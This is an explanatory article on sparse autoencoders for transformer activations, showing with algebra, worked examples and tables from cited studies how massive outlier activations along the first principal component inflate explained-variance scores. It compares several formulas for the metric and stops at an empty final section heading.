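# How outlier activations distort reconstruction metrics for sparse autoencoders

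## Sparse autoencoders and outlier activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a feature, a property that the larger network represents, such as the language of a text. SAEs are a common tool for interpreting transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers usually judge whether an SAE has worked by how close its output is to its input.

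How closely a reconstruction matches the original activations depends on the measure used. In many transformers, a few tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) have activations thousands of times larger than the typical value, and squared-error measures give those tokens most of the weight.

### The residual stream

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

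$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here h_i is the vector that enters block i, and F_i is the block's computation. The running vector h is the residual stream, and each number in it is one activation. RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalisation, rescales the vector to a fixed length before the block reads it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives both equations for the Llama family of models. The equations omit a learned scale for each coordinate, which one can fold into the block's first weight matrix. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which is similar but also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.

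The normalisation acts only on the copy of the residual stream that a block reads, so nothing stops the stream itself from growing. A large value that one block writes stays there until a later block writes its negative.

### Encoder, decoder and objective

An SAE usually takes its input from one point in the residual stream, often the output of a middle layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical design:

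$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathrm{ReLU}[W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - \mu - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}])$$

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + Dz$$

The first equation, the encoder, subtracts the average activation μ and a learned offset from the input x, then multiplies the result by a matrix to get m numbers, one for each latent (a single unit of the SAE). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and zeroes the rest. In the second equation, the decoder, each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength in z, to get the reconstruction x̂. Delisle and Tan set m to four times d and k to 64, so their SAE for GPT-2 describes a 768-number vector with at most 64 of 3,072 latents.

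Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens. This error is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, so missing one coordinate by 10 adds as much to the total as missing a hundred coordinates by 1. Most designs also hold each column of D at length one. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, explains that without this constraint, the network can shrink the latents' strengths and make up for it with longer columns.

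### Four ways to enforce sparsity

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. An SAE with a high enough L0 could reconstruct almost any activation, but its description of that activation would be of little use, so every design needs some way to keep L0 low.

The oldest of the four uses ReLU to produce exact zeros and adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the strengths in z. This sum is the L1 norm, which is used in place of L0 because a count has zero gradient almost everywhere. The penalty pulls a latent's strength below its correct value even when the latent is the right one. For example, if one latent with a unit-length direction has to reconstruct a component of size a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites this shrinkage as a reason to prefer TopK, which needs no penalty and sets L0 directly.

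TopK keeps the k largest strengths for every token, whether the token is easy or hard to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can keep more than others. A token's code would then depend on the other tokens in its batch, so at inference the SAE switches to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest strengths kept in a number of batches. JumpReLU uses a threshold in both training and inference, passing a strength unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold θ and returning zero otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes θ as a learned parameter.

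According to their equations, these designs respond differently to a very long input vector. Ignoring offsets, doubling the input doubles every encoder output. TopK still selects the same latents, but more latents exceed a fixed threshold. With BatchTopK, the long vector can take up a larger share of the batch's fixed total of active latents. The L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so a latent that fires at 5,000 adds a thousand times as much to the penalty as one that fires at 5, whereas TopK counts each as one active latent.

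### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and outlier tokens

The literature uses "outlier" for several things that need separate names. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation", loosely defined as a single number in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude around it. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest such value was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Among some 40,000 activations for a short sentence, the paper reports at most four massive ones, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533.

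An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large at a substantial share of tokens. Dettmers and colleagues described such coordinates in 2022 as outlier features, and Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguished them from massive activations. A massive activation is a single value at one token and one coordinate, whereas an outlier dimension includes a coordinate's values at every token. Using the 2022 criterion (a magnitude above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and more than 25% of layers, in over 90 of 100 sequences), Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies outlier dimensions in the last layer of several models and finds no massive activations there, so the two can also occur at different depths.

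An outlier token is one whose vector is many times longer than usual. A single massive activation is enough to produce one. If every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector had magnitude 1, its length would be 64. Changing one coordinate to 2,622 would make the vector about 41 times longer. Delisle and Tan counted large-norm tokens in Wikipedia text and found 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. These shares depend on passage length. They cut passages off at 128 tokens, so opening tokens alone made up about 1% of the data, and would make up a smaller share with longer passages.

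Writers often call such activations "heavy-tailed", but the term is loose here. In statistics, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential, so there is no natural upper scale. Massive activations instead form a small, tight cluster far from all other values. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one averaged −1,277.5 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. The usual summary statistic, excess kurtosis, can't distinguish the two cases. It compares the fourth power of the deviations with the squared variance and equals zero for a normal distribution. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for a small transformer, but a variable that takes one large value 1% of the time and is zero otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 95 without having a tail. Vemula therefore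 measures the size of outliers separately from their structure, meaning whether the same coordinates are large every time.

### How large they are, and where they sit

Most of the early measurements come from models that are now old, and they leave open whether newer models show the same phenomenon. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 checkpoints from eight model families, and 20 of them met the 2024 criterion. The size of the largest activations varied enormously, as this selection shows. The ratio compares the largest activation with the median magnitude in the same token's vector.

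| Model | Largest activation | Ratio to median | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 55 | no |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 2,600 | yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1,100 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 570 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 2,600 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 7,200 | yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 22,000 | yes |

Outlier size does not depend on parameter count alone. The largest activation in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, is less than one-twentieth the size of the largest in the dense model Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a large peak but fails the criterion because the other values in the same vector are also large.

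The low values in Qwen3.5 are probably due in part to its design. Every fourth layer uses full attention, with a gate on its output, and the rest use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that the large values in such hybrids peak just before each full attention layer, and that output gates greatly shrink them but don't remove them.

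In conventional transformers, massive activations follow a simpler pattern over depth. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant, and begin to shrink only at layer 30 of 32. Chen and colleagues saw the same jump and plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but a more gradual rise in Gemma and Qwen3.5. The input to an SAE at a middle layer of most models will therefore include massive activations.

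The first token nearly always has massive activations. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at that token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral-7B and several other models, they appear at further punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". Excluding the first token therefore solves the problem in only some models.

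### Early feed-forward blocks write them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the large values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, nearly always feed-forward ones, which they called step-up blocks. Later blocks add little to the affected coordinates, typically a hundredth to a thousandth of the massive value. A step-down block near the end of the network then adds roughly the same numbers with the opposite sign.

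Their account of the mechanism begins with the form of the feed-forward block. In these models it takes two linear readings of its input, passes one of them through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the two together. If SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the input, and for the affected coordinates one term dominates:

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

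Here h is the normalised input, s is a direction that the affected coordinates nearly share, and λ is a large constant. A token whose vector points along s produces large activations in all these coordinates at once; for other tokens the product is negligible. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its vector towards s. In a test of whole vocabularies, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Something similar happens with punctuation, because early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

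Some of this account is contested. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SiLU behaves in this near-identity way in only a few models. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the normalisation just before the feed-forward block, though they agree that the block is the main cause. Large activations can also arise without a feed-forward block. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, activations peaked at 3,818 in the standard design and still reached 637 in a version made of attention blocks alone.

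Delisle and Tan provide causal evidence. They took the direction along which middle-layer activations vary most and deleted that component from the output of one early feed-forward block at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting it at layer 1 raised the model's prediction loss from 2.60 to 10.91, while deleting a random direction did not change the loss. In GPT-2, the same edit to either of two early blocks had almost no effect, which suggests that no single early block in that model is indispensable.

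### Attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set the activations to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model evidently depends on these activations being present, but they act like a constant and carry almost no information about the text.

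The model uses the constant in attention. An attention head gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it. Those weights must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is useful to the head. In practice, much of the weight then goes to the first token, regardless of its content, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives jump together around layer 2.

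Normalisation connects the two by making tokens with massive activations nearly identical before they reach the attention block. In the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate at 2,622 and the others at 1, RMSNorm reduces the large coordinate to 64, the maximum in 4,096 dimensions, and the others to about 0.02. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token, so a head can learn to put its spare attention weight on any token with a vector like this.

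Attention sinks do not require massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalisation at each block's output, which cut the peak activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of attention sinks almost unchanged, at 44.7% compared with 46.0%. They conclude that the large values are a by-product of where designers place the normalisation. Vemula takes the opposite view, based on a model with a separate, protected stream for its final answer. The outlier reappeared in that stream, as would be expected if it served a function. Whichever explanation is correct, an SAE trained on an existing model still has to handle the massive activations that model has learned.

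### Vector length and squared error

RMSNorm also makes a block's computation depend only on the direction of the vector it reads, not its length, because multiplying a vector by any positive number leaves its normalised form unchanged. Squared reconstruction error depends on both direction and length.

Suppose an SAE returns the outlier vector from the example with every coordinate 10% too small. The next block receives exactly the same input as it would without the SAE, but the squared error is about 68,800. An ordinary vector in the example, with every coordinate at 1, has a squared length of 4,096. The harmless error on the outlier is therefore as large as the error from replacing almost seventeen ordinary tokens with zeros, which would destroy everything the model had computed about them. Training that minimises squared error will prioritise reducing the error on the outlier.

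Vector length still affects the model's computation somewhat, because each block adds its output to the stream without rescaling it. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If an SAE halved the length of an outlier vector, every later update would turn it about twice as far.

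## How one direction dominates squared error and explained variance

The score that researchers most often report for a trained SAE is based on squared error, which the SAE also minimises in training. A handful of outlier tokens can largely determine that score, and the reasons follow from a short piece of algebra.

### Mean squared error and explained variance

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared length of the reconstruction error, averaged over tokens:

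$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Some code also divides by d, the number of coordinates, which only changes the unit. MSE is hard to compare across models because it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the MSE by 100. Based on figures from Delisle and Tan, their SAEs had an MSE of about 571 in GPT-2 and 379 in Pythia-1.4B, but GPT-2's activations also have about three times as much variance.

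The usual remedy is to divide by that variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here x̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error from predicting x̄ for every token. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, predicting the mean gives an FVU of 1, and anything worse exceeds 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. The order of the two models reverses when measured by FVU, which is 0.0044 for GPT-2 and 0.0086 for Pythia-1.4B.

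*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure of quality because reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations. Its SAE, trained on activations from patches of aircraft images, reached an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. The paper concludes that the sparse representation preserves most of the information in the original activations. That inference depends on how the variance is spread over directions.

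### Splitting the error along PC1

The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most. Let v₁ be a vector of length one in that direction, and let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Any vector is the sum of a part along v₁ and a part at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = (v_1 \cdot e)^2 + \lVert P_\perp e\rVert^2, \qquad P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^{\top}$$

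where P⊥ deletes the part along v₁. The centred activation x − x̄ splits in the same way. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". Write V₁ for the variance along PC1 and V⊥ for the content variance, so that the total is V₁ + V⊥. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}(v_1 \cdot e)^2}{V_1 + V_\perp} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp e\rVert^2}{V_1 + V_\perp}$$

Multiplying and dividing the first term by V₁ and the second by V⊥ turns each into an FVU of its own, with a weight in front:

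$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU_{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU_{content}}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{V_1}{V_1 + V_\perp}$$

FVU_PC1 is the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the reconstruction misses, and content FVU is the same fraction for the remaining directions combined. The ordinary FVU is the weighted average of the two, where the weight on FVU_PC1 is w₁, PC1's share of the total variance. This holds exactly for any direction, but PC1 gets the largest weight.

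If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term disappears and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU_{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU_{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

This ratio, the dominance factor, is 2 when PC1 holds half the variance, 10 when it holds 90% and 1,000 when it holds 99.9%. The decomposition also gives a baseline for explained variance. A reconstruction that gets PC1 exactly right and returns the mean in every other direction scores w₁, PC1's share of the variance. If that share is 99.9%, a dictionary can score 99.9% without learning any content in the other directions.

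### A worked example

Suppose each text is 128 tokens long, and the first token's activation is 1,130 units away from the others along one direction. The part of each activation in the remaining directions, its content vector, has a squared length of 100, and the content vectors average to zero. The first token's displacement is then 113 times the length of a content vector.

A quantity that equals a with probability p, and is otherwise zero, has variance a²p(1 − p). The variance along the outlier's direction is therefore

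$$V_1 = 1130^2 \times \tfrac{1}{128} \times \tfrac{127}{128} \approx 9{,}898$$

The content variance is 100, so this direction is PC1 and its share of the total variance is 9,898/9,998, or about 0.99. If an SAE reconstructs the displacement exactly but leaves 30 of the 100 units of squared content length unexplained at every token, the MSE is 30 and the FVU is 30/9,998, or 0.003. Explained variance is 99.7%, although 30% of the content is missing.

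In the reverse case, the SAE treats content exactly as before but leaves out the outlier's displacement. The squared error at that one token rises by 1,130², or about 1.28 million, which adds 9,976 to the average over 128 tokens. Explained variance falls to about zero, even though the reconstructions of the other 127 tokens haven't changed.

The table adds three further cases with the same activations.

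| Reconstruction | MSE | Explained variance | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement exact, 30% of content missing | 30 | 99.7% | 0.30 |
| Displacement exact, all content missing | 100 | 99.0% | 1.00 |
| Displacement 10% too small, 30% of content missing | 130 | 98.7% | 0.30 |
| Displacement missing, 30% of content missing | 10,006 | −0.1% | 0.30 |
| Displacement missing, content exact | 9,976 | 0.2% | 0.00 |

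A dictionary that captures only the outlier scores 99.0% on explained variance, while one that reconstructs the content perfectly at every token but misses the outlier scores 0.2%. The metric can also misrank SAEs that both score high. An SAE that captures 70% of the content but underestimates the outlier's magnitude by 10% ranks below one that captures only the outlier.

The score also depends on text length. With 512 tokens per text instead of 128, outliers are a quarter as frequent and PC1's share falls to 0.96. The SAE in the first row then scores 98.8% instead of 99.7%, although its error on every token is unchanged.

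### Measurements in language models

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama-3.1, two of Gemma-2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs used the TopK design described earlier, with 64 active latents per token. They trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, taken from the output of each model's middle layer on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1, which Delisle and Tan estimated from 50,000 activations, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

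They computed total and content FVU for nine of the models on 200,000 held-out tokens, averaging over three or five SAEs with different random seeds.

| Model | PC1 share | Explained variance | Content unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
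| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B have the highest explained variance of the nine models and the worst content reconstruction. Reconstructing PC1 alone would explain 99.89% of the variance in that model, so everything else the 14,336 latents capture adds less than 0.08 percentage points. The nine models rank in almost the same order by explained variance as by PC1 share, with only Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-160M swapped, so comparing explained variance across models mostly compares their outliers.

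The ratio in the last column matches 1/(1 − w₁) to within 0.2% in every model. This match is a limited test of the formula, because the decomposition is an identity and any gap between the two numbers equals the share of the total error that lies along PC1. The measurement does show that ordinary SAE training reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, since Delisle and Tan found less than 0.3% of the total error along it. To do as well in the worked example, an SAE would have to reconstruct the displacement of 1,130 to within about 3.

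Most of the missing content is at ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, based on the reported errors, the 1.9% of tokens with the longest vectors account for about a quarter of the error outside PC1. In a separate test that excluded tokens whose vectors were more than ten times the median length, similar SAEs still failed to explain 27.8% of the content variance.

The SAEs had still learned much of the content outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that reconstructs activations from a fixed set of high-variance directions. On the same tokens, PCA with the 64 components after PC1 left 54% of this content unexplained in GPT-2 and 59% in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the SAEs left 14% and 32%. This difference barely shows in explained variance. If both methods reproduced PC1 exactly, PCA would score about 98.3% in GPT-2 and the SAEs about 99.6%.

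The same compression affects comparisons between SAEs for a single model. When Delisle and Tan raised the number of active latents in their GPT-2 SAEs from 32 to 128, the unexplained content fell from 18.3% to 11.3%, while explained variance rose only from 99.17% to 99.49%. Both metrics still rank the SAEs in the same order, because total FVU is content FVU multiplied by a constant as long as every SAE reconstructs PC1 equally well. Explained variance becomes misleading when someone reads it as an absolute measure or uses it to compare SAEs that differ in how well they reconstruct the outliers.

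Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, a vision transformer, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share among image patches was 96.2%. Their SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance but left 34% of the content unexplained. They then modified the network so that 50 neurons wrote their outlier activations to an extra token, which they excluded from the SAEs' data. PC1's share dropped to 4%. With new SAEs, explained variance fell by about 40 points, to 58.5%, while unexplained content rose by only about 9 points, to 43%.

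The meaning of the aircraft study's score of 0.9978 depends on PC1's share. If the share were 4%, the SAE would have missed about 0.2% of the content. At DINOv2's original share, it would have missed about 6%, which would still support the paper's conclusion. At Qwen-2.5-7B's share, PC1 alone would score higher than 0.9978.

### Changes across layers and positions

PC1's share varies widely within one model. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured 5% in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1 (counting from 0), 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stayed above 90% up to layer 7, fell to 45% at layer 10 and rose to 64% after the last layer. The final normalisation reduced it to 6%. In three copies of the model with random weights, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so the dominant direction comes from training.

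If an SAE at each layer of Pythia-160M reconstructed PC1 exactly and missed 20% of the content, explained variance would be 82% at layer 0, 98.7% at layer 4 and 89% at layer 10. A plot of explained variance against depth would make SAEs appear to work best in the middle of the network, even though they missed the same share of the content at every layer.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different measure, an entropy that is low when a few directions dominate the activations. This entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and later recovers. The paper tracks six models and identifies massive activations as the main cause.

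The first token often carries the massive activations, so leaving it out of the evaluation makes PC1 much less dominant in some models, but not in all. Delisle and Tan dropped the first position and recomputed PC1 on the remaining tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3%, which reduces the dominance factor from 29 to 1.03, and the change in GPT-2 was almost as large. The share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B, because these models also have outliers at later positions.

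The result for Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the special start marker that its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally puts before each text. Without the marker, PC1 held 98% of the variance, and dropping the first position only lowered this to 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, PC1 held 9% of the variance without the marker and 77% with it. The PC1 share therefore has to be calculated from the same tokens, prepared in the same way, as the score it is meant to qualify.

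### When the SAE fails on the outliers

The SAEs discussed so far reconstructed PC1 well, which made their scores too high. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found the opposite problem in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They studied how long features stay active over a stretch of text and, as a check, measured how well released SAEs reconstruct the activations of five models. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

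The first token of each text was always an outlier. From the middle of the network on, Qwen3-8B sometimes had a second one, usually a digit in one collection of texts and an early content word in the other. Cagnetta and Acevedo decided to exclude every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the median, after first discarding the start marker in models that use one. The exact cut-off made no difference, because a wide gap separated the two groups of tokens. With the outliers gone, the SAEs explained more than 70% of the activations at every layer of every model. (Their formula measures squared length without subtracting the mean, one of several variants of explained variance.)

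In the other four models, the exclusion changed the score by less than 0.03, so outliers do not distort every evaluation. The difference probably comes from how the SAEs were trained. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B are from the Qwen-Scope release. According to Delisle and Tan, its developers removed activations of extreme length from the training data, which would have left these SAEs no chance to learn to reconstruct outliers.

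Delisle and Tan also produced this failure on purpose by training SAEs on GPT-2 activations after removing all those more than ten times the median length. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs had a slightly higher explained variance than standard ones, 90.7% against 90.6%. On all tokens, the standard SAEs scored 99.6% and the SAEs trained without the long activations scored about −253%.

In the worked example, the SAE only left out the outlier's displacement, and content FVU stayed at 0.30. In this experiment, the real SAEs also made large errors in other directions on outliers, and their content FVU rose to 76.9. Removing PC1 from the calculation thus corrects for outliers only when the SAE reconstructs them well.

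### Whether PC1 deserves the credit

PC1 is a real part of the activations and the model uses it, but that doesn't by itself show that an SAE's high score for reconstructing it is justified. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component in the middle layer with its overall average, leaving the rest of the vector alone. The prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61, and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. The same edit along random directions hardly changed either loss. Putting the filtered SAEs' reconstructions into GPT-2 also led to a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs, so the filtered SAEs' terrible score on all tokens partly reflected a real defect.

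The third claim is weaker, because the model needs very little information from this component. Delisle and Tan repeated the edit using the average PC1 component at each token position instead of the overall average. In Llama-3.1-8B the loss returned to 2.60, and in GPT-2 and both Gemma-2 models it returned to within 0.005 of the original. In these models, a short table of numbers, one per position and the same for every text, can replace PC1. This agrees with what Sun, Chen and colleagues found, that massive activations act like constants, and with what Shi and colleagues observed, that the first token's vector becomes nearly the same for every input once an early layer has amplified it.

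Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B are exceptions. With position averages, Qwen's loss was still 4.44, and Pythia also recovered only a little. This is probably because their outliers occur at varying positions, so the model needs a way to identify which tokens are outliers. That is information about the text, and an SAE that preserves it deserves some credit, though labeling each token "outlier" or "not outlier" might supply most of it.

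PC1 also seems to carry little information about a text's sentiment, topic or emotion. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise these from a model's activations. Across eight models, average accuracy was 79% to 86% with the full activations and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points after they removed PC1. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing. PC1 did predict some other quantities. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, perhaps because the token after the start marker is always hard to predict.

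The objection therefore shows that an evaluation should not ignore PC1, but it does not justify giving PC1 99.9% of the weight. That weight reflects squared length, which need not correspond to how much the model relies on PC1 or how much text-specific information PC1 carries. Reporting the errors for PC1 and the content separately avoids having to choose a weight. For the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, the error along PC1 is at most about one millionth of the variance along PC1, while the error in the content is one third of the content's variance.

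## Several formulas share the name explained variance

The definition of explained variance used so far divides the summed squared errors of all tokens by the total variance. Other formulas with the same name compute a ratio for each token or coordinate and then average the ratios, and one does not subtract the mean. In the worked example, all of these formulas would give 70% without the outlier token, but with it their results range from 70% to 99.7%.

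### Four ways to divide error by variance

Let xₙ be the activation at token n of N, eₙ the reconstruction error at that token, and x̄ the mean activation. The first two formulas differ only in whether they sum before dividing or after:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_A = \frac{\sum_n \lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

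The subscripts come from Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, who compared the two formulas in an online discussion. FVU_A, the FVU of the previous section, is a weighted average of the per-token ratios in FVU_B, with each token weighted in proportion to its squared distance from the mean. An outlier token therefore has a very large weight in FVU_A, while in FVU_B every token has weight 1/N.

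A third version works coordinate by coordinate. It computes an FVU for each of the d coordinates and averages them:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{dim}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_n e_{n,j}^2}{\sum_n (x_{n,j} - \bar{x}_j)^2}$$

Here every coordinate has equal weight, however little it varies. Within a coordinate, tokens far from the mean still dominate the ratio, so an outlier can distort it for the few coordinates with massive activations but has little effect on the rest.

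The fourth version replaces the variance in FVU_A with squared length:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_0 = \frac{\sum_n \lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n\rVert^2} = \mathrm{FVU}_A \cdot \frac{V}{V + \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where V is the total variance. This uncentred FVU weights tokens by their squared distance from zero instead of from the mean. It is never higher than FVU_A, so the explained variance that goes with it is never lower. Predicting the mean for every token, which earns nothing under FVU_A, earns the mean's share of the average squared length.

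### The worked example under each formula

FVU_A gives the 99.7% from earlier for an SAE that reproduces the outlier's 1,130-unit displacement exactly but misses 30 of the 100 units of squared content length at every token.

For FVU_B, each token's ratio depends on its distance from the mean, and the outlier shifts the mean by 1,130/128, or 8.8 units, along PC1. An ordinary token's squared distance from the mean is now 178, with 100 from its content and 78 from the shift. This lowers the token's ratio from 0.30 to 30/178, or 0.169. The outlier's own ratio is 30 divided by about 1.26 million, which is practically zero. The average over all 128 tokens is 0.167, so the explained variance is 83.3%.

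The SAE thus gets credit at 127 tokens for reproducing a constant, because all ordinary tokens sit at the same point along PC1 and a fixed offset in the decoder can put their reconstructions there. If outliers of size a make up a fraction p of the tokens, they add p(1 − p)a² to the variance in FVU_A (9,898 in the example) and p²a² to each ordinary token's denominator in FVU_B (78 in the example). Averaging per token makes the distortion much smaller, but the score still depends on the size and frequency of the outliers. With the SAE's errors unchanged, an outlier twice as far away would raise the explained variance under FVU_B from 83% to 93%, and texts of 256 tokens would lower it to 75%.

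The per-dimension average depends on how the directions line up with the coordinates. If the content is spread evenly over 100 coordinates and PC1 lies along another, each content coordinate has an FVU of 0.30 and the PC1 coordinate has an FVU of zero. The average is 0.297, so the explained variance is 70.3%. If the axes are rotated so that PC1 is spread equally over all 101 coordinates, each coordinate contains about 98 units of outlier variance and only one unit of content variance, and the explained variance returns to 99.7%. Rotation doesn't change the results of the other three formulas, because they use only lengths. Real models are usually closer to the first case, since their massive activations occupy very few coordinates.

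The table applies all four formulas to the reconstructions from the previous section. The values for the uncentred formula assume that the ordinary tokens lie at zero along PC1.

| Reconstruction | FVU_A | FVU_B | Per dimension | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement exact, 30% of content missing | 99.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% | 99.7% |
| Displacement exact, all content missing | 99.0% | 44.2% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
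| Displacement 10% too small, 30% of content missing | 98.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% | 98.7% |
| Displacement missing, 30% of content missing | −0.1% | 82.5% | 69.3% | 0.7% |
| Displacement missing, content exact | 0.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Each entry is explained variance, or one minus the corresponding FVU. FVU_B and the per-dimension average rank the five reconstructions mainly by their content and barely change when the outlier is lost. This is also a defect, because some models depend heavily on their massive activations. Under FVU_B, an SAE that captures no content still scores 44%, purely because of the shifted mean.

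### The K-means comparison

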